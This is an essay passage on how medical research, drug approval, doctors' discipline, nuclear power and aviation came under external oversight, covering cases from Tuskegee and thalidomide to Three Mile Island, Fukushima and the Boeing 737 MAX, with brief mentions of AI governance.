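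In another experiment, researchers gave hepatitis virus to children at a state institution for the mentally disabled. The parents had agreed, but Beecher complained that nothing indicated what the researchers had told them about the hazards (reproduced in History of Vaccines, *Vaccine Testing and Vulnerable Human Subjects*).

Beecher did not name the researchers, but he wrote that they worked at leading medical schools, university hospitals and government institutes. He found the cases easily, and his first list of 17 studies soon grew to 50, only two of which mentioned consent. He also read 100 consecutive studies from 1964 in an excellent journal, and 12 of them seemed unethical to him. Beecher was the only judge and the sample was small, but he pointed out that the problem would be serious even if he was right about only a quarter of the 12.

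Some colleagues accused him of exaggerating. More objected that he was judging the 1950s by the standards of a later time. Rothman replies that outsiders were horrified as soon as they read about the experiments, which is hard to explain if nobody yet knew that such things were wrong. Relevant standards also existed at the time. In 1947 the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg had declared the subject's voluntary consent essential. Since 1953 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had required a committee's approval for experiments at its own research hospital.

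*Report on Charge III*, a 1973 government inquiry by Katz, Brown and colleagues, suggests that Nuremberg had so little effect because the concentration camp experiments were too cruel for ordinary researchers to recognise a milder form of the same problem in their own work.

### Beecher's faith in the conscientious researcher

Beecher did not want outsiders to police research. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler write in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that he thought researchers should try to get consent but doubted that patients could ever be fully informed. He also did not advocate ethics committees. He thought the best protection was an intelligent, informed, conscientious, compassionate and responsible investigator.

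This argument has some merit. A committee reads the plan before the experiment starts, but the investigator is there when a patient's fever rises and can stop the experiment at once. A careless investigator can also get a signed consent form from a frightened patient who has understood very little.

But Beecher's own evidence suggests that the investigator's conscience was a less dependable safeguard than he hoped. The researchers he described had good reputations, so a patient could not have told them apart from the conscientious ones. Beecher, who became the best-known critic of unethical research, may not have recognized ethical problems in his own work at the time. In a 1965 lecture he admitted that past work in his laboratory "could have been criticized" on ethical grounds.

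The profession did not welcome the criticism either. Harkness and colleagues report that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected an earlier version of Beecher's paper, and that some of his colleagues thought he had broken professional etiquette by airing his concerns in public. Maurice Pappworth, an English doctor, went further in 1967 and named researchers in a book. One of them, Franz Ingelfinger, argued years later in *Unethical in Medical Ethics* that misuse of medical ethics was harming research and making the public distrust doctors. He had a personal reason to say so, but others have made the same complaint since his death.

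Government policy was already moving away from Beecher's view. In February 1966, four months before his paper appeared, the US Surgeon General required a committee of the researcher's colleagues to approve any human experiment funded by a Public Health Service grant. After the paper came out, legislators wrote to the NIH asking what it would do. A public funding agency can check whether a committee met and what it decided, but it has no comparable way to check whether an investigator is compassionate.

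### Forty years at Tuskegee

The Public Health Service had its own study that nobody had reviewed. In 1932 it had begun recording the effects of untreated syphilis, using poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study included 600 men, 399 of whom had the disease. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it to them.

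The study was no secret among doctors. Its results appeared in medical journals, including the one published by the Milbank Memorial Fund, a charitable foundation. The fund also paid for the men's burials, to encourage their families to agree to autopsies. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, raised ethical concerns with the official in charge in 1966, according to the fund's timeline of its involvement (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2022). In 1969 the director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which by then ran the study, called a panel to consider it. Most members were CDC researchers, and one worked for the Milbank Memorial Fund. The panel recommended that the study continue.

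These people knew what penicillin could do, but they did not ask the men, and none of them had the job of speaking for the men. Katz and colleagues, whom the government appointed after the scandal broke, could not find out how the 1969 panel had reached its decision, because the only record was an unofficial summary. They also found that the study's principal investigators had requested the review.

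Six years of complaints inside the service had not ended the study. In July 1972 Buxtun gave the story to the Associated Press, and the government announced the end of the study that November.

Katz and colleagues concluded that self-regulation by investigators "could not be relied on to control research practices". They supported committee review but thought the existing committees had vague standards, worked in isolation and rarely checked a study again after approving it. They wanted Congress to create a permanent national board that included members of the public. It would be independent of the health department, which they thought conducted and funded too much research to judge it impartially. The board would publish important decisions so that others could criticise and learn from them, as lawyers do with court rulings.

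Instead of creating that board, Congress passed the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions applying for the department's research money to set up review boards and established a temporary commission to work out the ethical principles. At most five of the commission's 11 members could be researchers. Three were physicians, and the others included lawyers, ethicists and the president of the National Council of Negro Women.

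The commission's Belmont Report appeared in 1979, and the US Department of Health and Human Services reproduces it in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles, each corresponding to a question reviewers can ask a researcher.

| Principle | Meaning | Question for the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Let people decide for themselves, and protect those who cannot fully do so | What will you tell the subjects, and can they freely refuse? |
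| Beneficence | Do no harm, and weigh possible benefits against risks | Could you learn the same thing with less danger? |
| Justice | Share the burdens and benefits of research fairly | Why have you chosen these people? |

The Tuskegee researchers would have found the third question awkward to answer. The commission admitted that its principles would not settle every dispute. It gave prisoners as one example, since respect might mean letting them volunteer for an experiment or protecting them from pressure to do so.

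### Who sits on a review board

An institutional review board (IRB) has real power. eCFR's *Organization and Personnel*, part of the online edition of federal regulations, sets the US membership rules for boards that review drug trials. A board needs at least five members, who cannot all come from one profession. At least one must work mainly outside science, and at least one must have no connection to the institution, personally or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may answer questions about it but may not take part in the review.

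The board must be satisfied that the researchers have reduced the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits and knowledge the study is likely to produce, that subjects are chosen fairly and that the researchers will seek informed consent. eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations* allows the board to approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and to suspend a study that breaks its conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. The board must review each study again at least once a year. The institution's managers may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not go ahead with one that it has refused, a protection that few reviewers inside AI companies have.

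Even so, an IRB is only partly external. Most are based at universities, which choose the members and benefit from the research grants. On a five-member board, four can be employees of the institution. Such a board can meet with three members present and approve a study by two votes to one. A nonscientist must attend, but the member from outside the institution need not.

An IRB's job is also limited to protecting the people in the experiment. Under the rules, it is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying what a study discovers, including effects on public policy.

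### Do review boards prevent harm?

Nobody has good evidence of how much harm IRBs prevent. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) that the two agencies overseeing about 2,300 boards had never assessed how well reviews protect people and had no validated way to measure it. The health department has since consulted experts on possible measures but has not adopted any.

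The agencies know little more about individual boards. One aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021. At that rate, the FDA would need about 17 years to visit 2,300 boards once each.

Commercial boards, which belong to no research institution, have fewer ties to the researchers, but some policymakers fear that a business paid to review studies will review too many too quickly. These boards' share of certain reviews of experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. In an undercover test reported in 2009, GAO sent three commercial boards a plan for testing a fictitious medical device, and one approved it. GAO also registered a fictitious review board with the health department, whose officials explained that registration was never meant to be a meaningful check. The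 test showed that an outside board's approval could be worthless, though three boards are too few to show how common such failures are.

Critics also blame IRBs for delaying valuable research. In the early 2000s, hospitals in Michigan tried a short checklist for inserting catheters into large veins, and infections fell by about two-thirds. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research ruled that the project was research on human subjects and should have had full ethical review and consent. The hospitals stopped collecting data until the office reversed its position a few months later. The checklist reminded doctors of steps such as washing their hands, so the delay was more dangerous to patients than the research was.

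Defenders reply that IRBs do much of their good by deterring unethical proposals. A researcher who knows that a board will read the plan is unlikely to propose injecting senile patients with cancer cells, and no statistics record the experiments that people never proposed. This is plausible for the sort of study Beecher described, but it is a weaker defence of months of review for a harmless questionnaire. Regulators can address that problem by exempting low-risk work or speeding up its review, as American rules already do to some extent, without trusting researchers with the dangerous cases.

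### Thalidomide and the burden of proof

Governments took more control over drugs than over experiments. A 1938 American law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object in time, usually within 60 days. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that was already popular in West Germany. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined.

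Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, while the company complained to her superiors. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, many of whom died. The United States had few cases, some of them because the company had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors to try on patients.

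In 1962, Congress amended the law to require companies to provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as evidence that it was safe. Companies also could not sell a drug until the FDA approved it, whereas before, a drug went on sale if the FDA did nothing. These changes moved the burden of proof fully to the maker, who knew most about the drug and had the money to test it.

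Thalidomide is an odd argument for the whole of this reform. Kelsey had kept it off the American market under the old law, and a test of effectiveness would not have stopped it, because it worked well enough as a sedative. The new requirement was meant to stop companies from selling drugs that did nothing.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law did more harm than the problem it was meant to fix. He used data from before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and found that they had introduced fewer than half that many. He saw little sign that these drugs were better on average than the earlier ones. If he was right, the law had kept many useful medicines from patients but few useless ones. Other critics pointed to the "drug lag", the years that American patients waited for medicines already on sale in Europe.

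Part of Peltzman's case is that regulators who fear blame will delay drugs too much, even if they have good judgement and no stake in the drug company. If an official approves a drug that cripples children, the public sees the children and wants to know who was responsible. If the official delays a drug that would have prevented heart attacks, the families of those who die never learn that it might have saved them.

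Peltzman's numbers are more open to dispute. The flow of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell, though less steeply, in Britain, which had no such law at the time. Regulation probably caused only some of the American decline. Peltzman may also have overestimated how well doctors could spot useless drugs on their own. When the FDA reviewed products that had entered the market between 1938 and 1962, it judged 1,051 of 3,443 not effective for their intended uses.

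Waiting could also protect patients. Britain allowed the heart drug practolol in 1970, while the United States held back. Practolol helped many patients, but it damaged the eyes of some and caused dangerous abdominal scarring in others. Its maker withdrew the tablets a few years later.

Peltzman's point about incentives still holds despite these replies, and it is a reason to count delay as a harm and to give regulators enough staff to avoid it. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992 to pay for more reviewers, typical review times fell by roughly half within a decade. Faster review may also have done harm. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed their data. None of this is evidence that the companies would have judged the drugs better themselves.

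### Trials that the maker pays for

Making companies prove their claims means that interested parties produce most of the evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical research, examined what difference this makes. It drew on 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between the two.

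| Finding | Ratio, industry-funded to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment) | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

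For example, if 60 of every 100 studies without industry funding found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings about side effects, too few to tell whether funding affected those findings.

Cochrane's reviewers found no difference between industry-funded and other studies on most standard measures of method, and the industry-funded studies did better on blinding. The usual checklists for bias therefore do not explain the favourable results. A company can run an excellent trial against a weak dose of a rival's drug, or measure the one outcome on which its own drug does well. It may also fund trials of drugs it has good reason to expect will work, which would raise its success rate without any bias. Cochrane concluded that bias exists,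 but its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Funding trials of promising drugs would not explain conclusions that are more favourable than the study's own results.

A regulator that can demand all the trial results has evidence that the journals leave out. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published literature on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's records. In the published literature, 94% of the trials appeared positive. The FDA had all 74 trials, including many that the companies had not published, and judged 51% of them positive. Someone as expert as the FDA's staff who read only the journals would still have overestimated how often the trials were positive.

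### Bristol, Shipman and the doctors' regulator

Most patients never take part in a clinical trial and rely instead on an ordinary doctor. In Britain, the General Medical Council (GMC) could strike a bad doctor off the register. Doctors made up most of the council for well over a century, until two scandals ended that arrangement.

Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, began raising concerns in 1990 about the number of babies dying after heart surgery there. He collected figures, but senior colleagues resisted him and the operations went on until 1995. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more infants died there between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. It found that most of the staff were dedicated and cared about their patients, but that some lacked insight into their own performance, a small group held power, and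 nobody outside the unit was clearly responsible for checking its results.

In 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, of murdering 15 patients, and an inquiry under the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims. The General Medical Council (GMC) had let him go on practising with a warning after he was convicted in 1976 of forging prescriptions to feed his own addiction to a painkiller. It could not have known what he would do. But Smith concluded in 2004 that the GMC had too often put fairness to doctors ahead of protecting patients, partly because doctors elected so many of its members.

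In 2003 the GMC shrank from 104 members to 35, with doctors still in the majority. In 2009 it became a council of 24, half of them doctors, and an independent commission appointed all the members. Since 2012 a separate tribunal service has heard the cases that the GMC's investigators bring, and doctors have had to show regularly that they are fit to practise.

The reforms have weaknesses. Regular checks might well have missed Shipman, who was popular with his patients and falsified their records. Outsiders had also failed to stop him. In March 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying, but the police investigated badly and he killed three more people. Stricter discipline can also be hard on doctors. A review for the GMC found that 28 doctors had died by suicide or suspected suicide between 2005 and 2013 while the GMC was investigating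 them, but could not establish how many would otherwise have lived. Nobody has shown that having non-doctors as half the council made patients safer. The better argument for the change is that patients bear the consequences of the GMC's decisions and had too little say in them.

### What medical experts could and could not supply

Medicine had people who could see that something was wrong. Beecher, Kelsey and Bolsin were all doctors, and each needed medical knowledge to recognise the danger. An outsider reading the heart unit's records might not have known how many deaths to expect. Ethical oversight would have been worse without experts.

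The outcome depended on whether the expert who noticed the problem could do anything about it. Bolsin relied on the goodwill of colleagues whose work he was criticising, and eventually moved to Australia. Kelsey also faced an angry company, but it did not employ her and could not sell the drug while her objections stood. Neither a better education in ethics nor a kinder character would have given Bolsin that independence or the power to block what he objected to.

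Expertise was also no substitute for the consent of the men at Tuskegee. Even if the 1969 panel had been right that the study was scientifically valuable, the men would still have been entitled to refuse, because the health at risk was their own.

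## How did nuclear power and aviation come to be checked from outside?

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the agency that employed her did not sell drugs. Nuclear power in the United States began without that separation. For 20 years, the agency that judged whether reactors were safe also had the job of persuading companies to build them. Aviation's regulator had a similar conflict, and it later let aircraft makers choose many of the people who checked their designs. Both industries now have outside overseers who can stop a company, mostly as a result of serious failures. People who think about AI also draw on this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the nuclear case.

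### An agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which already ran the nuclear weapons programme, to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) explains that officials feared losing a "nuclear power race" to the Soviet Union. They knew an accident could destroy the industry, but they worried that strict rules would scare off investors.

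The two jobs soon came into conflict. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts advised that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC gave the companies a construction permit anyway, reasoning that they could answer the remaining questions before the reactor started up. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the finished reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

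A more damaging episode began in late 1970, when researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. A reactor core stays hot after it shuts down, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must supply more before the core melts. In the tests, steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The model was only nine inches long, compared with 144 inches for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. The agency was under pressure to license plants faster, and its chairman was asking President Nixon to support a new type of reactor. The AEC had already moved money from safety research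 on existing reactors to that project.

The AEC's engineers had some grounds for confidence in the emergency cooling. It worked in the serious accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, once the operators let it run. But outsiders in 1971 had no good reason to believe the AEC's reassurances, because the agency would have wanted to reassure them whether or not the system worked. Walker credits the AEC's regulatory staff with imposing many requirements that the industry opposed, but even that work was hard to trust because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

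According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which did both, to a fox guarding a henhouse, while President Nixon, facing an energy crisis, wanted an agency that would concentrate on licensing plants and presumably do it faster. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law splitting up the AEC on 11 October 1974. The NRC opened the following January to take over the regulatory work, and a separate energy research agency took over the rest.

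### What went wrong at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and sharply reduced the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity got out.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published that October, concluded that the equipment was good enough that, without human error, the accident would have been minor. But the commission put only part of the blame on the operators, whose training had not prepared them for what they saw. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had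 closed.

The companies had also missed a clear warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same maker, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same events at higher power could expose the core, and asked the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when the valve stuck open at Three Mile Island.

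Kemeny's commission was equally critical of the NRC. It found that the agency concentrated on licensing new plants, paid too little attention to those already running, and still had some of the AEC's promotional outlook. Congress had split the AEC, but the NRC had inherited its regulatory staff and many of their habits. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980) adds that the NRC had long known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident but had not considered most of them important. A regulator can therefore be formally independent and have the relevant facts, yet fail to act on them.

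The NRC then tightened its rules on training and on the design of control rooms, stationed at least two inspectors at each plant and set up an office to study malfunctions. It was slower to judge how well companies managed their plants. According to the American Nuclear Society, the agency had long believed it should regulate plants, not people, for fear that owners would stop feeling responsible for safety if the government interfered in their business. The industry also resisted inspections of its management. Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022) recounts that in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred on management to a body the companies had created.

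### The best case for self-regulation

That body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is the strongest counterexample to Brundage and colleagues' view that companies have a poor record of "checking their own homework". The companies that run American power reactors founded it in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, and they all belong to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced people from other companies' plants, watches the operators at work, interviews staff and compares what it finds with the industry's best practice. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

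The public does not see the rating, but at an annual meeting INPO shows the heads of all the companies how each plant has done. These peers are the people whose opinion matters most to a chief executive. The rating can also affect a company's insurance costs, since the industry insures its plants through a mutual company that requires INPO membership. One reader of a newsletter by Devanney, a critic of the NRC, had been through both INPO and NRC inspections and recalled that staff "would bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought it was wrong.

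| | NRC | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Commissioners whom the president appoints | The companies that own the plants |
| What it mainly asks | Does the plant meet the legal requirements? | Is it as well run as the best plants? |
| Who learns the results | The public, with some exceptions | The company, its peers, the insurer and, in part, the NRC |
| What it can do | Fine a company, refuse a licence, shut a plant | Embarrass a chief executive, raise insurance costs, threaten expulsion |

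Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of how this worked. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business. Federal law also requires the owner of every other large reactor to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. A well-run company therefore has a selfish reason to care about a distant, badly run one. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation and thinks it shows that an industry can regulate itself remarkably well.

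The plants improved. In 1980 American reactors produced a little over half the electricity they could have produced at full power all year, and since about 2000 they have produced around 90%. Emergency shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to fewer than one. INPO was not the only possible cause. Over the same period the NRC was tightening its rules, operators were gaining experience, and owners who sold power in competitive markets had more to gain from avoiding stoppages. INPO's effect is hard to separate from these because there was no similar industry without INPO to compare.

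The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a better example of what INPO could do alone. A chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert records that INPO found the plant's performance still declining in December 1985. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the company that owned the plant, calling standards there "unacceptably low". In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. Pate then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment, and early in 1988 its chairman and president left. INPO's pressure probably helped to remove the two executives, but the company had ignored INPO for more than a year and shut the plant only when the NRC forced it to.

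After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge spill, the presidential Oil Spill Commission considered whether the oil industry should have its own INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that Pate and INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, explained to the commission how INPO worked. William Reilly, who co-chaired the commission, liked the idea, but only if the body was "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority" (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The commission concluded in *Changing Business as Usual* that the industry would not reduce the risks enough without effective government oversight, but that government could not do everything itself.

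Oil companies had less reason to cooperate than nuclear companies. When INPO began, most of its members were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their methods without losing anything. Oil companies bid against each other and guard their technology. They set up a safety centre in 2011, but they put it inside their main lobbying organisation, although the commission had warned against doing so.

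INPO's secrecy also prevents the public from checking its work. People may speak more freely to inspectors who will not publish what they say, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO's reports on safety incidents from a campaign group for roughly that reason. But a family living near a plant cannot look up its rating, so INPO may make that family safer without giving them assurance. In May 2026 the two bodies published the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, an account of American nuclear safety for other governments to review. The report gives readers more information, but INPO wrote the section on what the industry does, so that section is still the industry's description of itself.

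Having two sets of inspectors also did not guarantee that either would notice a danger. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where a valve had stuck in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the high-pressure water. INPO and the NRC had both missed the damage for years. The NRC had considered ordering the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to wait until February. Its inspector general later found that it had done so in large part to spare the owner the cost.

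### Capture before Fukushima

Japan had a government regulator, and it failed much more seriously. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament appointed a commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician, which interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The main nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the United States had abandoned a similar arrangement in 1974.

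The commission described how regulatory capture worked. Since 2006 the regulator and TEPCO had both known that a tsunami higher than the plant's site could cut off all power to the plant. The regulator knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this and did not order it to act. In the 1990s another safety body told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification. The regulators also knew less than the companies they oversaw. Both sides had reason to avoid stricter rules, which might force plants to close and would amount to admitting in court that the old rules had been inadequate.

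After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing power and cooling in an attack. Japanese officials learned of these measures but did not tell TEPCO about them. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if they had told TEPCO and it had acted.

In his preface to the English version, Kurokawa went further and called the disaster "Made in Japan", blaming a national habit of obedience. Critics objected that this excused the particular people who had made the decisions. The American record supports the critics, since the AEC had also kept quiet about safety problems to protect the industry, and Japanese culture cannot explain that.

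In 2012 Japan moved regulation to a new agency outside the industry ministry and restricted the agency's senior staff from returning to bodies that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the agency refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first such refusal. This is some evidence of independence, because the decision loses the reactor's owner a great deal of money and the old regulator had seldom been willing to impose such costs.

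### The cost of caution

Some supporters of nuclear power think that regulators have done more harm by being too strict than by being too lenient. Reactors emit almost no carbon dioxide or soot, while coal smoke kills many people every year. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. If rules made reactors so expensive that companies built coal plants instead, the rules may have caused deaths, though, as with delayed drugs, nobody can identify the victims.

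American reactors became much more expensive from the 1970s on, and regulation was one of the causes. After Three Mile Island, companies had to redesign and rebuild parts of half-finished plants while paying interest on the loans. But companies had already been cancelling orders for years, as growth in demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became more expensive. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers. Safety rules affect some of these factors, so the study doesn't show exactly how much regulation contributed, but it suggests that weaker rules alone would not have made reactors cheap.

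Weak regulation can also cause a country to lose its nuclear power. Within about a year of Fukushima, Japan had shut down all its reactors, including many that the tsunami did not reach, and burned more gas, oil and coal instead. Matthew Neidell and colleagues later estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown had led to more than 1,000 extra deaths, mainly because people heated their homes less in winter. This seems to be an argument both against the public's caution and for better regulation before the accident.

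American policy has been moving closer to the views of critics of strict regulation. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank EIRP, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. In 2000 the agency began to concentrate its inspections on the problems most likely to cause an accident, which can both save money and improve safety. More recent changes are harder to judge. In 2024 Congress told the NRC not to limit the use of nuclear energy unnecessarily, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners.

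Deadlines could prevent years of pointless delay. But the new instructions also bring back a little of the AEC's double role, and the dismissal could make other commissioners wary of refusing a licence. The NRC's staff already had reasons to be cautious about speaking up. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2017), a long-standing critic of the NRC, credited it with improving the safety culture at several plants but argued that NRC managers dismissed similar warning signs within the agency.

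### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe before it can carry paying passengers. An airliner has far too many components for the FAA's own engineers to check, so for decades the agency has authorised some of the maker's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA once appointed these employees individually and dealt with them directly, but under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed them itself. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, and an FAA office of just over 40 people supervised it.

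This arrangement combines internal review with external oversight. The representatives have the government's authority and an insider's knowledge, but Boeing pays them and decides their promotions. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the new 737 MAX, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

The MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

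Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development and had got the FAA to agree to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know that the software had become more powerful. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. Boeing had a commercial reason to play the software down, because it had promised one airline a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

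The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and none told the agency. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, conducted during the MAX's certification. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it.

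The system depended on the people surveyed to put the FAA's interests ahead of their employer's, but more than a quarter of them feared what might happen if they reported pressure. The survey does not show that anyone approved a part they thought was unsafe, and it had no comparison with other manufacturers. The Oil Spill Commission describes a similar survey on the Deepwater Horizon a few weeks before the explosion, in which 46% of crew members felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. In both cases, the company had evidence of this fear on file before anyone died.

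Defenders of delegation have a reasonable case. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take another 10,000 employees and $1.8 billion a year. US airlines also had their safest period under delegation, with two passenger deaths in accidents between March 2009 and the end of 2024. And the FAA's own employees made one of the worst decisions in the MAX affair. After the first crash, they estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime of roughly 45 years. They let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the next crash came within five months.

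In December 2020 Congress reformed the system but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the company's choice of representatives and give them advisers at the agency whom they can contact directly. A manager who interferes with the representatives' work can be fined. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about software that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's command, and the agency must review the critical parts of a new design before it delegates their certification.

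These changes do more to reduce the pressure on the representatives than to change the company they work for. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted four bolts. The next month an expert review required by Congress found that Boeing's employees could still face interference and retaliation, though less easily than before. The FAA put more of its own inspectors in the factory and limited how many MAX planes Boeing could build each month, a penalty that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA could not have imposed.

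### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Aviation had already missed a chance to learn from a near miss, similar to the one the nuclear industry had after Davis-Besse in 1977. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 burst open over Ontario and damaged the controls, but the crew landed safely. Federal investigators recommended changes to the door. The head of the FAA accepted a promise from the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, to arrange the changes with the airlines, and did not order them. In 1974 another DC-10, which had not received all the changes, lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people.

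Later that year a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake in the same place and survived. They reported it to United, which warned only its own pilots.

The FAA responded by asking pilots and controllers to report their mistakes, but found that people hesitated to report to an agency that could take away their licences. So in 1976 it had NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collect the reports instead. NASA removes the names and circulates warnings. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation but usually imposes no penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received about two million reports, many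 about hazards that no inspector would have been there to see.

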